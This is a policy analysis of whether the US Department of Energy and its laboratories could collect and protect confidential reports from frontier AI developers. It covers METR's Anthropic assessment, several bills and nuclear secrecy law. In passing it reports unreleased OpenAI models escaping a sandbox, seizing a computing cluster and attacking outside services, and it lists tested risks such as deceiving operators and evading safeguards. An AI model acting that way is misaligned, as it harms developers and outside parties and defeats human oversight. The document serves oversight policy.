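# The Department of Energy and its national laboratories as holders of information on frontier AI development

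## What would the reports contain, and what is the Department of Energy?

The US Department of Energy (the Department) maintains the country's nuclear warheads, pays for much of its research in the physical sciences and runs programmes on energy supply. Some lawmakers also want it to hold confidential information about artificial intelligence (AI) from frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A development report is a confidential report from one of these companies to the government on its internal research, unreleased models or use of AI to build AI.

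### Automated AI research

Much of the interest in development reports comes from automated AI research, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produce better AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks this work into stages. Researchers think up ideas and decide which to try. They design experiments, which mostly means writing code and assembling data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines at once, and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results, which feed the next round of ideas. AI's role can range from suggesting hypotheses when a researcher asks for them to carrying out every stage with teams of artificial researchers.

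In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In a report that August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found empirical support for the letter's claim that full automation is getting close, and noted that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect it by 2028. In one of Anthropic's own tests, on an open problem in AI safety, its models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers, with each side given five to seven days.

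Governments have two reasons to care about the automation of AI research. First, if AI speeds up the research, dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing viruses, could arrive before anyone has built defences. Second, as people do less of the work, they may find it harder to follow. Chan and colleagues call this second problem the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could also narrow the gap, since AI systems leave logs that human researchers do not, and AI tools can help to check them.

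*When AI Builds AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no consensus among experts on whether AI progress will accelerate or level off. It adds that new data may not settle their disagreement, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. The same could be true of data from a reporting scheme. CSET still concludes that better access to indicators would be valuable.

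### The contents of a development report

There is no agreed template for the reports. IFP has the fullest list of what they might include, from general measurements of AI ability to the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. The items below are the ones that outsiders would find hardest to learn on their own.

The reports would cover the share of research that AI does. For each type of task, IFP would have companies disclose the scale and sophistication of the work they give to AI, and how often a person reviews it or steps in. A percentage alone would mislead, because a company could give AI nine tasks in ten and still depend on people for a crucial one, such as deciding what to train next. Chan and colleagues would therefore also track how researchers spend their time and how involved AI is in high-stakes decisions.

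The reports would also break down by activity the compute, or processing power, that a company buys or rents. Training a model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Companies also use compute to run experiments, generate artificial training data and serve customers. The breakdown would show which of these activities a company is prioritising. A shift towards experiments designed by AI would be one of the more direct signs that AI development was becoming automated.

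The gap between internal and released models matters because, as CSET observes, developers often put new models to work on their own research before the public sees them. Outside measurement lags accordingly. In August 2026 the research group Epoch AI, working from its own benchmarks, could see no recent speed-up in AI progress, according to IFP. Three months later Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still make out one jump and an otherwise unchanged trend, and that the scores of its internal models ruled this reading out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself in a loop.)

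The most technical part of the reports would cover training methods and data. IFP's list includes what data a company trains on, how much each ingredient of training has contributed to progress, and scaling laws, the formulas that relate the resources used in training to the ability gained. Developers once published this kind of information. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training data in detail in 2020, and Google published scaling laws in 2022.

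Finally, the reports would cover internal incidents. In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment), took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. IFP points out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, the two best-known state laws on frontier AI, would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Existing disclosure law doesn't cover most of the other items either.

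Some of these items would help a competitor much more than others. A rival would learn little about training from an embarrassing account of an escape from a sandbox, but a scaling law for reinforcement learning could save it months of experiments. Partly for this reason, Chan and colleagues suggest that four of their proposed metrics be reported confidentially to governments: AI use in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. Governments could collect even these as industry-wide totals, which would hide each company's figures but also which company had pulled ahead.

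### The METR redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest an outsider has come so far to reading a full development report. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic let it see measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, benchmark scores of internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the staff, and forecasts for a future model. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to a blog's summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

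METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

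The public cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny lists several items from METR's table of what it could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are close to what a government would most want to know.

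A British parliamentary committee then tried to get the missing parts. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, calling the material "highly commercially sensitive". White accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, wrote back the same day to ask for the report in confidence by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private.

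The redactions are good evidence that Anthropic places a high value on the information. They are weaker evidence that a rival could use it, because Anthropic chose what to redact and benefits from the redactions, and nobody outside the company can inspect what it removed. IFP argues that the leading American and Chinese companies already know the industry-level technical facts, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial concerns, though it makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Even if IFP is right about most of the list, the exception covers some of what a government would need to judge how fast a company is moving. A company could share that information with a confidential holder without making it public.

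### Four jobs for a government holder

Whoever holds development reports has to collect the information, keep it secret, understand it, and act on it or pass it to someone who can.

An outside body can collect this information either with a company's consent or through legal power. METR relied on consent, which has limits. According to Bot Mutiny, midway through the assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. An agency with statutory authority could require such a check, but its staff would still need to know what to ask for and notice when an answer was incomplete.

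Secrecy means protecting information from foreign spies and thieves, and from more ordinary leaks, such as an official moving to a rival company, a contractor having too much access, or someone releasing a document by mistake. Companies have less reason to resist giving information to a holder with a better record of secrecy, so this job affects the first.

The raw figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its risk report and keeps a private one. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The two organisations have already disagreed over one report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version of the August report, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic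 risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government reader without comparable skill would have had to rely on Anthropic's own assessment.

The last job conflicts with secrecy. A warning is useful only if somebody with authority (the president, a regulator, Congress) hears it in time and in enough detail to believe it, but each person who hears it could leak it.

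An institution can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another. The US Census Bureau collects confidential answers from most of the country and guards them well, but the law forbids it to give an individual's answers to the police or the tax authorities. METR gained access and had the expertise to use it, but could share only what Anthropic allowed. Byrne's committee has a public platform but, so far, no unredacted report.

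### The Department and its laboratories

The Department was created in 1977, but its core comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. A civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the project's laboratories and factories in 1947, and most of them passed to the Department thirty years later. The Department also inherited laws that make information on nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists.

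The Department of Energy has three missions in science, energy and nuclear weapons. Its Office of Science funds research in physics, chemistry, materials, biology and computing, and builds particle accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers that outside scientists can use. A group of energy offices works on reactors, fossil fuels, renewables and the electricity grid. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress created inside the Department in 2000, maintains the nuclear warheads, while the military operates the missiles and aircraft that carry them. NNSA also works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and supplies the reactors for the navy's ships and submarines. Another branch of the Department cleans up contamination from decades of weapons production.

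The Department's budget is a better guide to its mix of work than its name. In fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, the Department had roughly $50 billion. About half went to NNSA, a little over $8 billion to the Office of Science, and a similar amount to the clean-up.

Most of the technical work happens in the 17 national laboratories. Ten belong to the Office of Science, among them Argonne near Chicago, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Lawrence Berkeley in California. The three weapons laboratories belong to NNSA. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosives. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, engineers the rest of the warhead, including the parts that arm it and those that prevent it from going off by accident. Together these three employ more than 40,000 people, and they also do a great deal of unclassified science. The remaining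 four laboratories belong to other offices of the Department.

Very few of these people are civil servants. At every laboratory except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the government owns the site and equipment and sets the mission, while a contractor hires the staff and runs daily operations. The contractor may be a university, a company or a partnership formed for the purpose. Stanford University runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory, for example, and a partnership of Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System runs Los Alamos. A federal office at or near each site supervises the contractor, and the Department grades the contractor's performance each year. The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, and its defenders value it because it lets laboratories hire and pay scientists outside civil-service rules. Federal procurement rules give such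 laboratories unusual access to sensitive government and company data, and in return require them to act in the public interest and avoid conflicts of interest.

Most of the people who do the Department's work are therefore employed by contractors. The Department had around 16,000 federal employees at the start of 2025 and lost a few thousand in that year's staff cuts. Its contractors employ about 100,000. The imbalance is greater at NNSA, where roughly 2,000 federal staff oversee more than 60,000 contractor employees.

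A law that sent development reports to "the Department" would leave open who reads them. Federal officials at headquarters have the authority to demand a document or brief the White House, but most of the people with the scientific training to interpret it work for contractors at sites hundreds or thousands of miles away.

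## Which proposals would give the Department developers' information?

Since 2024, members of Congress have made four proposals that would give the Department a role in overseeing frontier AI. Only one, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would clearly let the Department demand much of what a development report contains, and developers would have to provide it only if the Secretary of Energy asked. None of the four has become law.

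### The Romney framework

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, a short outline addressing biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It would have required companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power to report large purchases and check who their customers were. A developer would notify the overseer before training a frontier model, and might also have to report on its safeguards and its defences against theft. The developer would then need a licence to release the model. A low-risk model could be released as open source, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers.

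The senators left open who the overseer should be, but offered four candidates: a new interagency body modelled on the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies, the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy, and a new agency. They included the Department of Energy because it has expertise in high-performance computing and oversees the national laboratories, and because it has long experience of handling national security matters, classified information and Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets.

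These reasons concern computers and secrecy. The framework does not describe the Department as knowing how companies build frontier models. Whichever body became the overseer would need "skilled AI scientists and engineers" and could borrow weapons and security specialists from other agencies. The framework also lists the Department as only one of four possible overseers, which is a weak endorsement. When Romney's group wrote a bill that December, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, the group chose Commerce.

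### The Department of Energy AI Act

In July 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act*, which was mainly a plan to expand the Department's own AI research. The original bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, created at least eight AI centres at the national laboratories and had the Department hire at least 500 researchers.

A smaller part of the bill would create a programme to "evaluate and mitigate" the safety and security risks of AI systems, in consultation with the Commerce Department and the defence, intelligence and homeland security agencies. The Secretary would draw up a taxonomy of dangerous abilities. The bill named seven to start with, including producing classified information, helping to design nuclear weapons, writing malware, deceiving a human operator and acting autonomously against human intentions.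 The version that came out of committee added vulnerability to data theft and a catch-all for emerging risks, but neither version listed the ability to do AI research.

The bill placed no duty on AI developers. The Department would have sought partnerships with companies and used existing law to protect whatever they chose to share, so it could have examined an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. The bill also proposed an Office of Critical and Emerging Technology to help the government respond quickly to "technological surprise". Development reports would serve much the same purpose, but the office would have drawn on the Department's own laboratories and facilities and had no right to company records.

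A similar House bill, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, had even less on risk. The bill, sponsored by Representatives Brandon Williams and Suzanne Bonamici, would have had the Department review its internal risk policies, write a taxonomy and fund research. The Senate bill cleared its committee in November 2024 but lapsed when that Congress ended, and AGORA now lists it as defunct.

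### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a much more forceful bill, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. The Secretary would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program inside the Department within 90 days of the bill's passage. Every covered developer would have to take part and provide, on request, the materials the programme needed. The bill's examples are the AI system's underlying code, the data used to train it, its model weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up a working AI model), and detailed information about its training and architecture.

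The programme would run classified tests to estimate how likely an AI system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and attempts by the system to deceive the people in charge of it. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, which are harder to test for in a laboratory. Red teams (testers acting as attackers) would try to defeat each model's safeguards, and the developer would get a formal report of the results.

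A developer could not deploy an advanced system unless it was complying with these duties, which means taking part in the tests and handing over what the Secretary requests. Anyone who broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. However, a company that had complied fully could release a model that had failed the tests badly, and S. 2938 gives the Secretary no power to stop it. In this respect the bill is weaker than the Romney framework, under which the overseer could refuse a licence.

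The sponsors meant the programme to lead to a permanent system. Within 360 days the Secretary would send Congress a plan for federal oversight of advanced AI, and update it every year. The plan would cover, among other things, what testing had revealed about "automated AI development capabilities". The Secretary would also use it to propose licensing rules and ways to monitor AI hardware continuously, and to say whether the work needed a new agency. Separately, the programme would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

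In the statements carried by Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* and FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, the bill's two sponsors explain why the government should test AI, but not why the Department of Energy should do it. The requirement for classified testing suggests that secrecy was part of the reason. If so, the bill has a gap, because it would give federal officials the source code and weights of the world's most valuable AI systems without any provision of its own to protect trade secrets. Companies would have to rely on general federal law.

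The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee, and the bill tracker PolicySoup still listed it there in June 2026.

### The ATOMIC Act

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, on 27 July 2026. It resembles a nuclear-only version of S. 2938. NNSA would establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program, and the national laboratories would do the testing. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), testers would check whether models reveal sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably in high-stakes situations. The Department would report to Congress after a year and then annually, and the programme would last seven years.

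According to Deseret News (2026), a Utah newspaper, the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model producing Restricted Data or instructions that would probably help someone to build or acquire a nuclear weapon unlawfully. The definition also covers loss of control over nuclear weapons, material or facilities; a foreign adversary or terrorist group gaining access to such an AI system; and scheming by an AI in connection with nuclear weapons or sites.

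Developers would provide "secure access" to their models and the technical information needed for a meaningful evaluation. The sponsors promise strong protection for trade secrets, a protection S. 2938 lacks. Their announcement includes no penalty for developers that refuse. Andrew Caprio, a legislative assistant to Maloy, described the bill to Deseret News as research rather than regulation, and said that any guardrails would be discussed later.

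The case for the Department is easiest to make here. A tester can't judge a model's answer about a warhead without knowing the correct one, and most people who know it work for the weapons laboratories or NNSA. The narrow scope also fits NNSA's funding rules. Section 3117 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* restricts NNSA's AI research money to nuclear security missions, although other bodies may use NNSA's resources for wider national-security work on AI if they pay the full cost. A broad programme to study how companies automate their research would probably have to be run by another part of the Department or funded from another source.

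As of early August, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker listed no action on the ATOMIC Act after its introduction. Both this bill and S. 2938 will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Tests rather than regular reports

| Proposal | Who is covered | What developers hand over | When | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney framework (April 2024) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or meant for work in the four risk areas; sellers and renters of large-scale computing | Notice of training; possibly reports on safeguards and security; the model, for evaluation | Before training and before release | No fines set; no release without a licence | Proposal only |
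| Department of Energy AI Act (July 2024) | No developer is obliged to take part | Whatever partners volunteer | No set time | None | Lapsed |
| S. 2938 (September 2025) | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Code, training data, weights, details of training and architecture | On request | At least $1 million a day; no deployment without compliance | In Senate committee in June 2026 |
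| ATOMIC Act (July 2026) | Developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years; Deseret News adds a compute test | Secure access and technical information for nuclear tests | Before public deployment, according to Deseret News | None in the sponsors' announcement | Introduced; no further action by early August 2026 |

None of these proposals would have developers report on their internal research at regular intervals, such as every quarter or every year. The Romney framework comes closest in timing, since the overseer would learn of each large training run in advance, but it focuses on protection against four kinds of threat. The annual reports in S. 2938 and the ATOMIC Act go from the Department to Congress.

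The main thing a government would want to learn from development reports is how fast AI research is changing, and a test measures only what one model can do at one time. METR needed much more than that to estimate the pace at Anthropic, including a comparison of two periods. If the Department ran only tests, it could find that a model could do a week of research unaided but not learn whether the company had given such work to ten copies of the model or ten thousand.

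The request power in S. 2938 could fill some of the gap. It clearly covers training methods and data, which are among the most closely guarded items in a development report. It may not cover AI's share of the research or the division of compute between activities. A developer could refuse to provide these because they are facts about a company, while the bill's examples all concern a particular AI system.

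The Secretary could reasonably reply that the examples do not exhaust the power, because they follow the words "may include", and that the information need only be "necessary to carry out the program". One of the programme's tasks is to help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human control, which is difficult without knowing how much AI contributes to building its successors. A company could answer that Congress had only testing in mind, since the bill asks for "comprehensive empirical evaluations" and the annual plan is supposed to draw on test results. A court might side with either. How much the Department collected would also depend on how determined the Secretary was, since the Secretary could create a reporting scheme by sending every developer the same questionnaire each quarter, or ask for almost nothing and still comply with the law.

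S. 2938 would not require developers to report incidents when they happen, so the Department would have to suspect an incident and then ask about it. This is true even of incidents that fit the bill's definition of loss of control. That definition includes an AI system that operates "beyond the scope intended by human designers", which is broad enough to cover the escape of OpenAI's models from their sandbox in July 2026.

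### Models used only inside the company

A developer could train a powerful model, use it internally for research and never release it. Such a model would contribute directly to automated AI research, and it is the kind outsiders would know least about. Whether S. 2938 covers it depends on two definitions.

The duty to take part and share information falls on a covered "developer". The bill defines a developer as a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including anyone who takes steps to start a training run. The definition does not require release, so the duty can begin months before the public hears of a model and can apply even if the model is never made public.

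The ban applies only when a developer "deploys" a system, which means releasing it, selling it or otherwise providing access to it outside the developer's custody. A private trial with a few customers would count as deployment, but use by the developer's own researchers would not, however many copies they ran.

Under the two definitions together, the Department could demand the code, weights and training details of an internal model and fine a company that refused, but it could not stop the company from using the model. It would have some indirect leverage, because the bill forbids deployment by any person who is not complying with the information duty and does not limit the ban to the system in dispute. On a literal reading, a company that withheld information about its internal model could not lawfully release its next commercial one. For a business that depends on frequent releases, this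 could hurt more than the fine.

A company could still argue that the duty never applied, because the system has to be "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". The bill takes its definition of commerce from federal firearms law, where it means, roughly, trade that crosses a state line. The company might say that a model which never leaves its own servers is a research tool and not an article of commerce. The Supreme Court gave this kind of argument some support in *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), when it held that a statute about workers "engaged in commerce" was narrower than one about anything "affecting commerce". The government could answer that a model writing the code for products sold across the country is in use in commerce in any ordinary sense.

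The government's answer seems better for most models, because the definition depends on the system's purpose and developers usually train models with customers in mind. That answer is weaker for a model built from the start only to do research or to train other models. Congress could settle the question by adding internal use to the definition of a developer.

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, does not require a company to tell the Department that an internal model exists. The Romney framework did require notice, before training, but it included no comparable power to demand weights or code. A bill that combined the Romney notice with the request power in S. 2938 would deal with secret models better than either does alone. The ATOMIC Act would help less, because Deseret News describes its tests as taking place before public deployment, and a model that is never released would have no date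 by which it must be tested.

### The compute threshold

S. 2938 counts a system as advanced, and so covers it, only if its training used more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. A leading AI chip of 2023 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so roughly 8,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would need a year to reach the threshold. The threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and the Romney framework used it too.

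A compute threshold is useful because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The threshold also spares universities and small companies. But it measures the computation that goes into a model, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount.

A developer with efficient enough methods could train most of a year's new models, perhaps including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. S. 2938 would not cover those models, so the developer could release them without putting them through the programme.

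The same developer might still fall under S. 2938 because of one larger model, but the Department would then have a clear right to information about only that model. The bill also does not require developers to declare training compute, so the Department would depend on each developer to say whether the law applied to it.

S. 2938 also does not specify whether the total number of operations includes failed runs, experiments that shaped the final design, or an earlier model's generation of training data. If these are excluded, a company could use an enormous amount of compute on research and then train an efficient final model that stays below the threshold.

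Automated AI research makes the weakness worse. If AI systems become good at discovering better training methods, a given level of ability will probably need less compute. The more successful the automation, the more capable a model could be while remaining exempt. Developers may use the saved compute to train bigger models, and some future systems will surely exceed 10^26 operations. But a law meant to detect an acceleration in AI research should not depend on a measure that the acceleration could lower.

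Updating the definition would be slow. Under S. 2938 the Secretary may propose a new one, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution of approval that becomes law. Like an ordinary amendment, this requires both chambers and normally the president's signature, so the Secretary gains little beyond the right to propose changes. The Romney framework proposed reviewing the threshold regularly, which would have suited a fast-moving field better, but it left open who would make the final decision.

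The ATOMIC Act identifies large developers in another way, by whether they have invested at least $2 billion in AI development over the previous five years. A company cannot avoid this test by training more efficiently. The test also suits development reports better than a compute threshold does, because those reports would describe the company as a whole, including how it divides its compute and how much research it leaves to AI. But it would miss a small developer with an unusually good method. Caprio responded to this worry by arguing that smaller developers, such as China's DeepSeek, largely learn from the answers of bigger companies' models, so testing the big models in effect tests the small ones. This is only partly true, because a developer can copy what a model knows without copying its safeguards, and DeepSeek also trains models of its own.

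The ATOMIC Act's sponsors mention only the $2 billion spending test, while Deseret News reports that heavy use of compute would also bring a company into the programme. The newspaper gives the bill's definition of advanced AI as 10^26 operations *per second*, but this must be the total number of operations, because reaching that speed would take about a hundred billion of the chips described above. If this definition determines which systems the laboratories may test, a company that meets the spending test could be in the programme while any model it had trained with less compute stayed exempt.

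## Could the law that protects nuclear secrets protect AI reports?

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* could not protect most AI reports. It can make information secret no matter who produced it, but only if the information is about nuclear weapons, nuclear materials or nuclear power. A report on how a company trains AI would normally fall outside the Act. The Department would then have to rely on ordinary classification, which is poorly suited to company information, or on trade-secret law, whose main penalty for leaks covers federal officials but not the contractor staff who run the laboratories.

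### Restricted Data

The Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

This definition doesn't mention who produced the data or who owns it. Most information is open until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, so lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that this holds even if a university student works the data out alone. It gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government then classified his work.

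Anyone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for up to ten years. A separate section of the Act punishes officials, contractors and contractors' employees, such as physicists at a weapons laboratory, who knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person.

The Department applies the rule to private citizens more cautiously than the statute might suggest. In 1998 it adopted a regulation in response to public-interest groups that objected to the whole idea of secret private information. Under the current version, *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and the decision must be in writing. The Department must then publish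 a notice, which need not reveal any details.

Restricted Data has no expiry date. *Control of Information*, the relevant part of the U.S. Code, requires the Department to keep reviewing the data and to declassify whatever can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Defense Department must agree if the data mainly concerns the military use of weapons, and the president settles any dispute. Leaked data remains classified. Officials may consider declassifying it if the leak is credible enough, but people with access must not confirm whether a published account is accurate.

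### Classification by executive order

Most other government secrets, such as military plans and intelligence sources, are classified under an executive order. President Obama issued the current one, Executive Order 13526 (*Classified National Security Information*), in 2009. It lets an authorised official classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it. The information must also belong to a listed category, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security.

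One category is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which is broad enough to include AI. But a company that invents a training method and keeps it on its own servers owns and controls it, so the order gives the government no power to classify the method.

The order also forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition and from classifying basic research that has no clear connection to national security. Unlike Restricted Data, information classified under the order normally has a set declassification date, usually within 25 years.

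The government has other ways to restrict private information. The *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* lets it keep a patent application secret, but this does little for methods that companies never try to patent. The government can also use export controls, as it did on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian-language *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе*. But Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that such controls have worked far less well for software and data than for physical goods. They also govern what a company sends abroad, so they would do little to protect a report in the Department's files.

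### The *Progressive* case

The best-known test of the "born secret" rule began in February 1979, when a left-wing magazine, *The Progressive*, sent the Department an article and asked it to check the facts. The writer, Howard Morland, had used interviews and public sources to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

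In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Judge Robert Warren accepted that courts should hardly ever block a publication in advance. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people, but that it might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He reasoned that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, the mistake could be corrected later, but if he wrongly allowed publication, he might contribute to a nuclear war.

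Warren had to explain why the case differed from the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had in 1971 allowed newspapers to print a secret history of the Vietnam War. He wrote that the "most vital difference" was that Congress had passed a statute on this particular kind of information.

No higher court ruled on his decision. After other publications printed the same information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article that November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The legal theory had critics from the start. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, pointed out that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or that it had leaked from a government source.

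Part of Warren's reasoning would apply to AI, because a leaked training method could also help a rival avoid blind alleys. But Congress has passed no comparable statute for AI, so the government would have to rely on the ruling's secondary argument, that the harm would have justified an injunction even without a statute. Warren required "direct, immediate and irreparable injury" to the nation, and a method that saves a competitor several months would rarely meet that standard. His ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

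### The SILEX case

Morland's article described secrets that the government already had. SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, is a clearer example of the government classifying a new private invention. An Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing it in 1992, and an American enrichment company, USEC, bought rights to it in 1996. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified parts of the process and announced this in a half-page notice, the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001).

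The owners did not object. According to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), an official called the process "non-adversarial". The work continued under the security rules of both countries, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed a commercial plant that would use the technology. So secrecy does not necessarily destroy a business, although an enrichment company already expects to need government licences and has only a few customers.

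SILEX was unusual, but there were other cases. Secrecy News first called it the only one, then corrected itself after current and former classification officials recalled a similar laser technology and some fusion research by a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s. The officials also pointed to a 1972 public notice in which the Atomic Energy Commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once a process had worked.

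That notice is a closer precedent for development reports than the SILEX decision is. In it, the Commission asked private researchers to tell the government about a technical milestone before the public knew of it. But the Commission had a legal basis for asking because the result might be Restricted Data, which a new method for training a language model would not be.

### Access permits

A company can also ask to see Restricted Data that the government holds. The Department issues access permits for civilian nuclear work under *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. The permits do not cover weapons design or anything Top Secret. Foreign companies and people who are not US citizens cannot apply, and each employee still needs a security clearance.

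The permits for uranium enrichment already contain something like a system of development reports. A company with a permit must report its technical results to the Department every quarter, including proprietary ones, and must let officials inspect its equipment and data at reasonable times. The Department can share the proprietary data with its contractors, but only under contracts that limit its use to the Department's work. If the company doesn't mark data as proprietary when submitting it, the company gives up any claim about how the Department uses that data.

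All but one of these terms would be a useful starting point for a law on AI. The exception requires the company to license its inventions and technical data to the government, and to other companies if the Department asks, in return for a reasonable royalty. A frontier developer would strongly oppose having to license its best methods to competitors.

Enrichment companies accept such conditions because they need the permit to work with Restricted Data. AI developers don't need a permit to use their own methods, so they have no reason to accept similar conditions. Congress would have to impose the reporting duty directly.

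### An unreleased training method

Suppose a developer finds a better way to choose practice problems for reinforcement learning, so that a model reaches the same scores with half the compute. The developer describes the method in a development report. Officials at the Department's headquarters read the report and send it to Lawrence Livermore for an expert opinion. Nothing in the report concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear energy, so the method is not Restricted Data.

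The Department might try to classify its copy under the executive order. It could plausibly argue that the method would help a foreign military, but it would also have to show that the government controls the information. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information, and here the company originated it. The Department would have a stronger case for classifying Livermore's opinion, because the laboratory would have produced that for the government, but the engineers who invented the method would then need a clearance to read the government's assessment of it.

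The company's own description would therefore depend for protection mainly on the laws covering commercial secrets. The *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job. An official at headquarters who told a rival about the method would break this law. The Act does not generally cover contractors, however, so a Livermore scientist who did the same would not break it.

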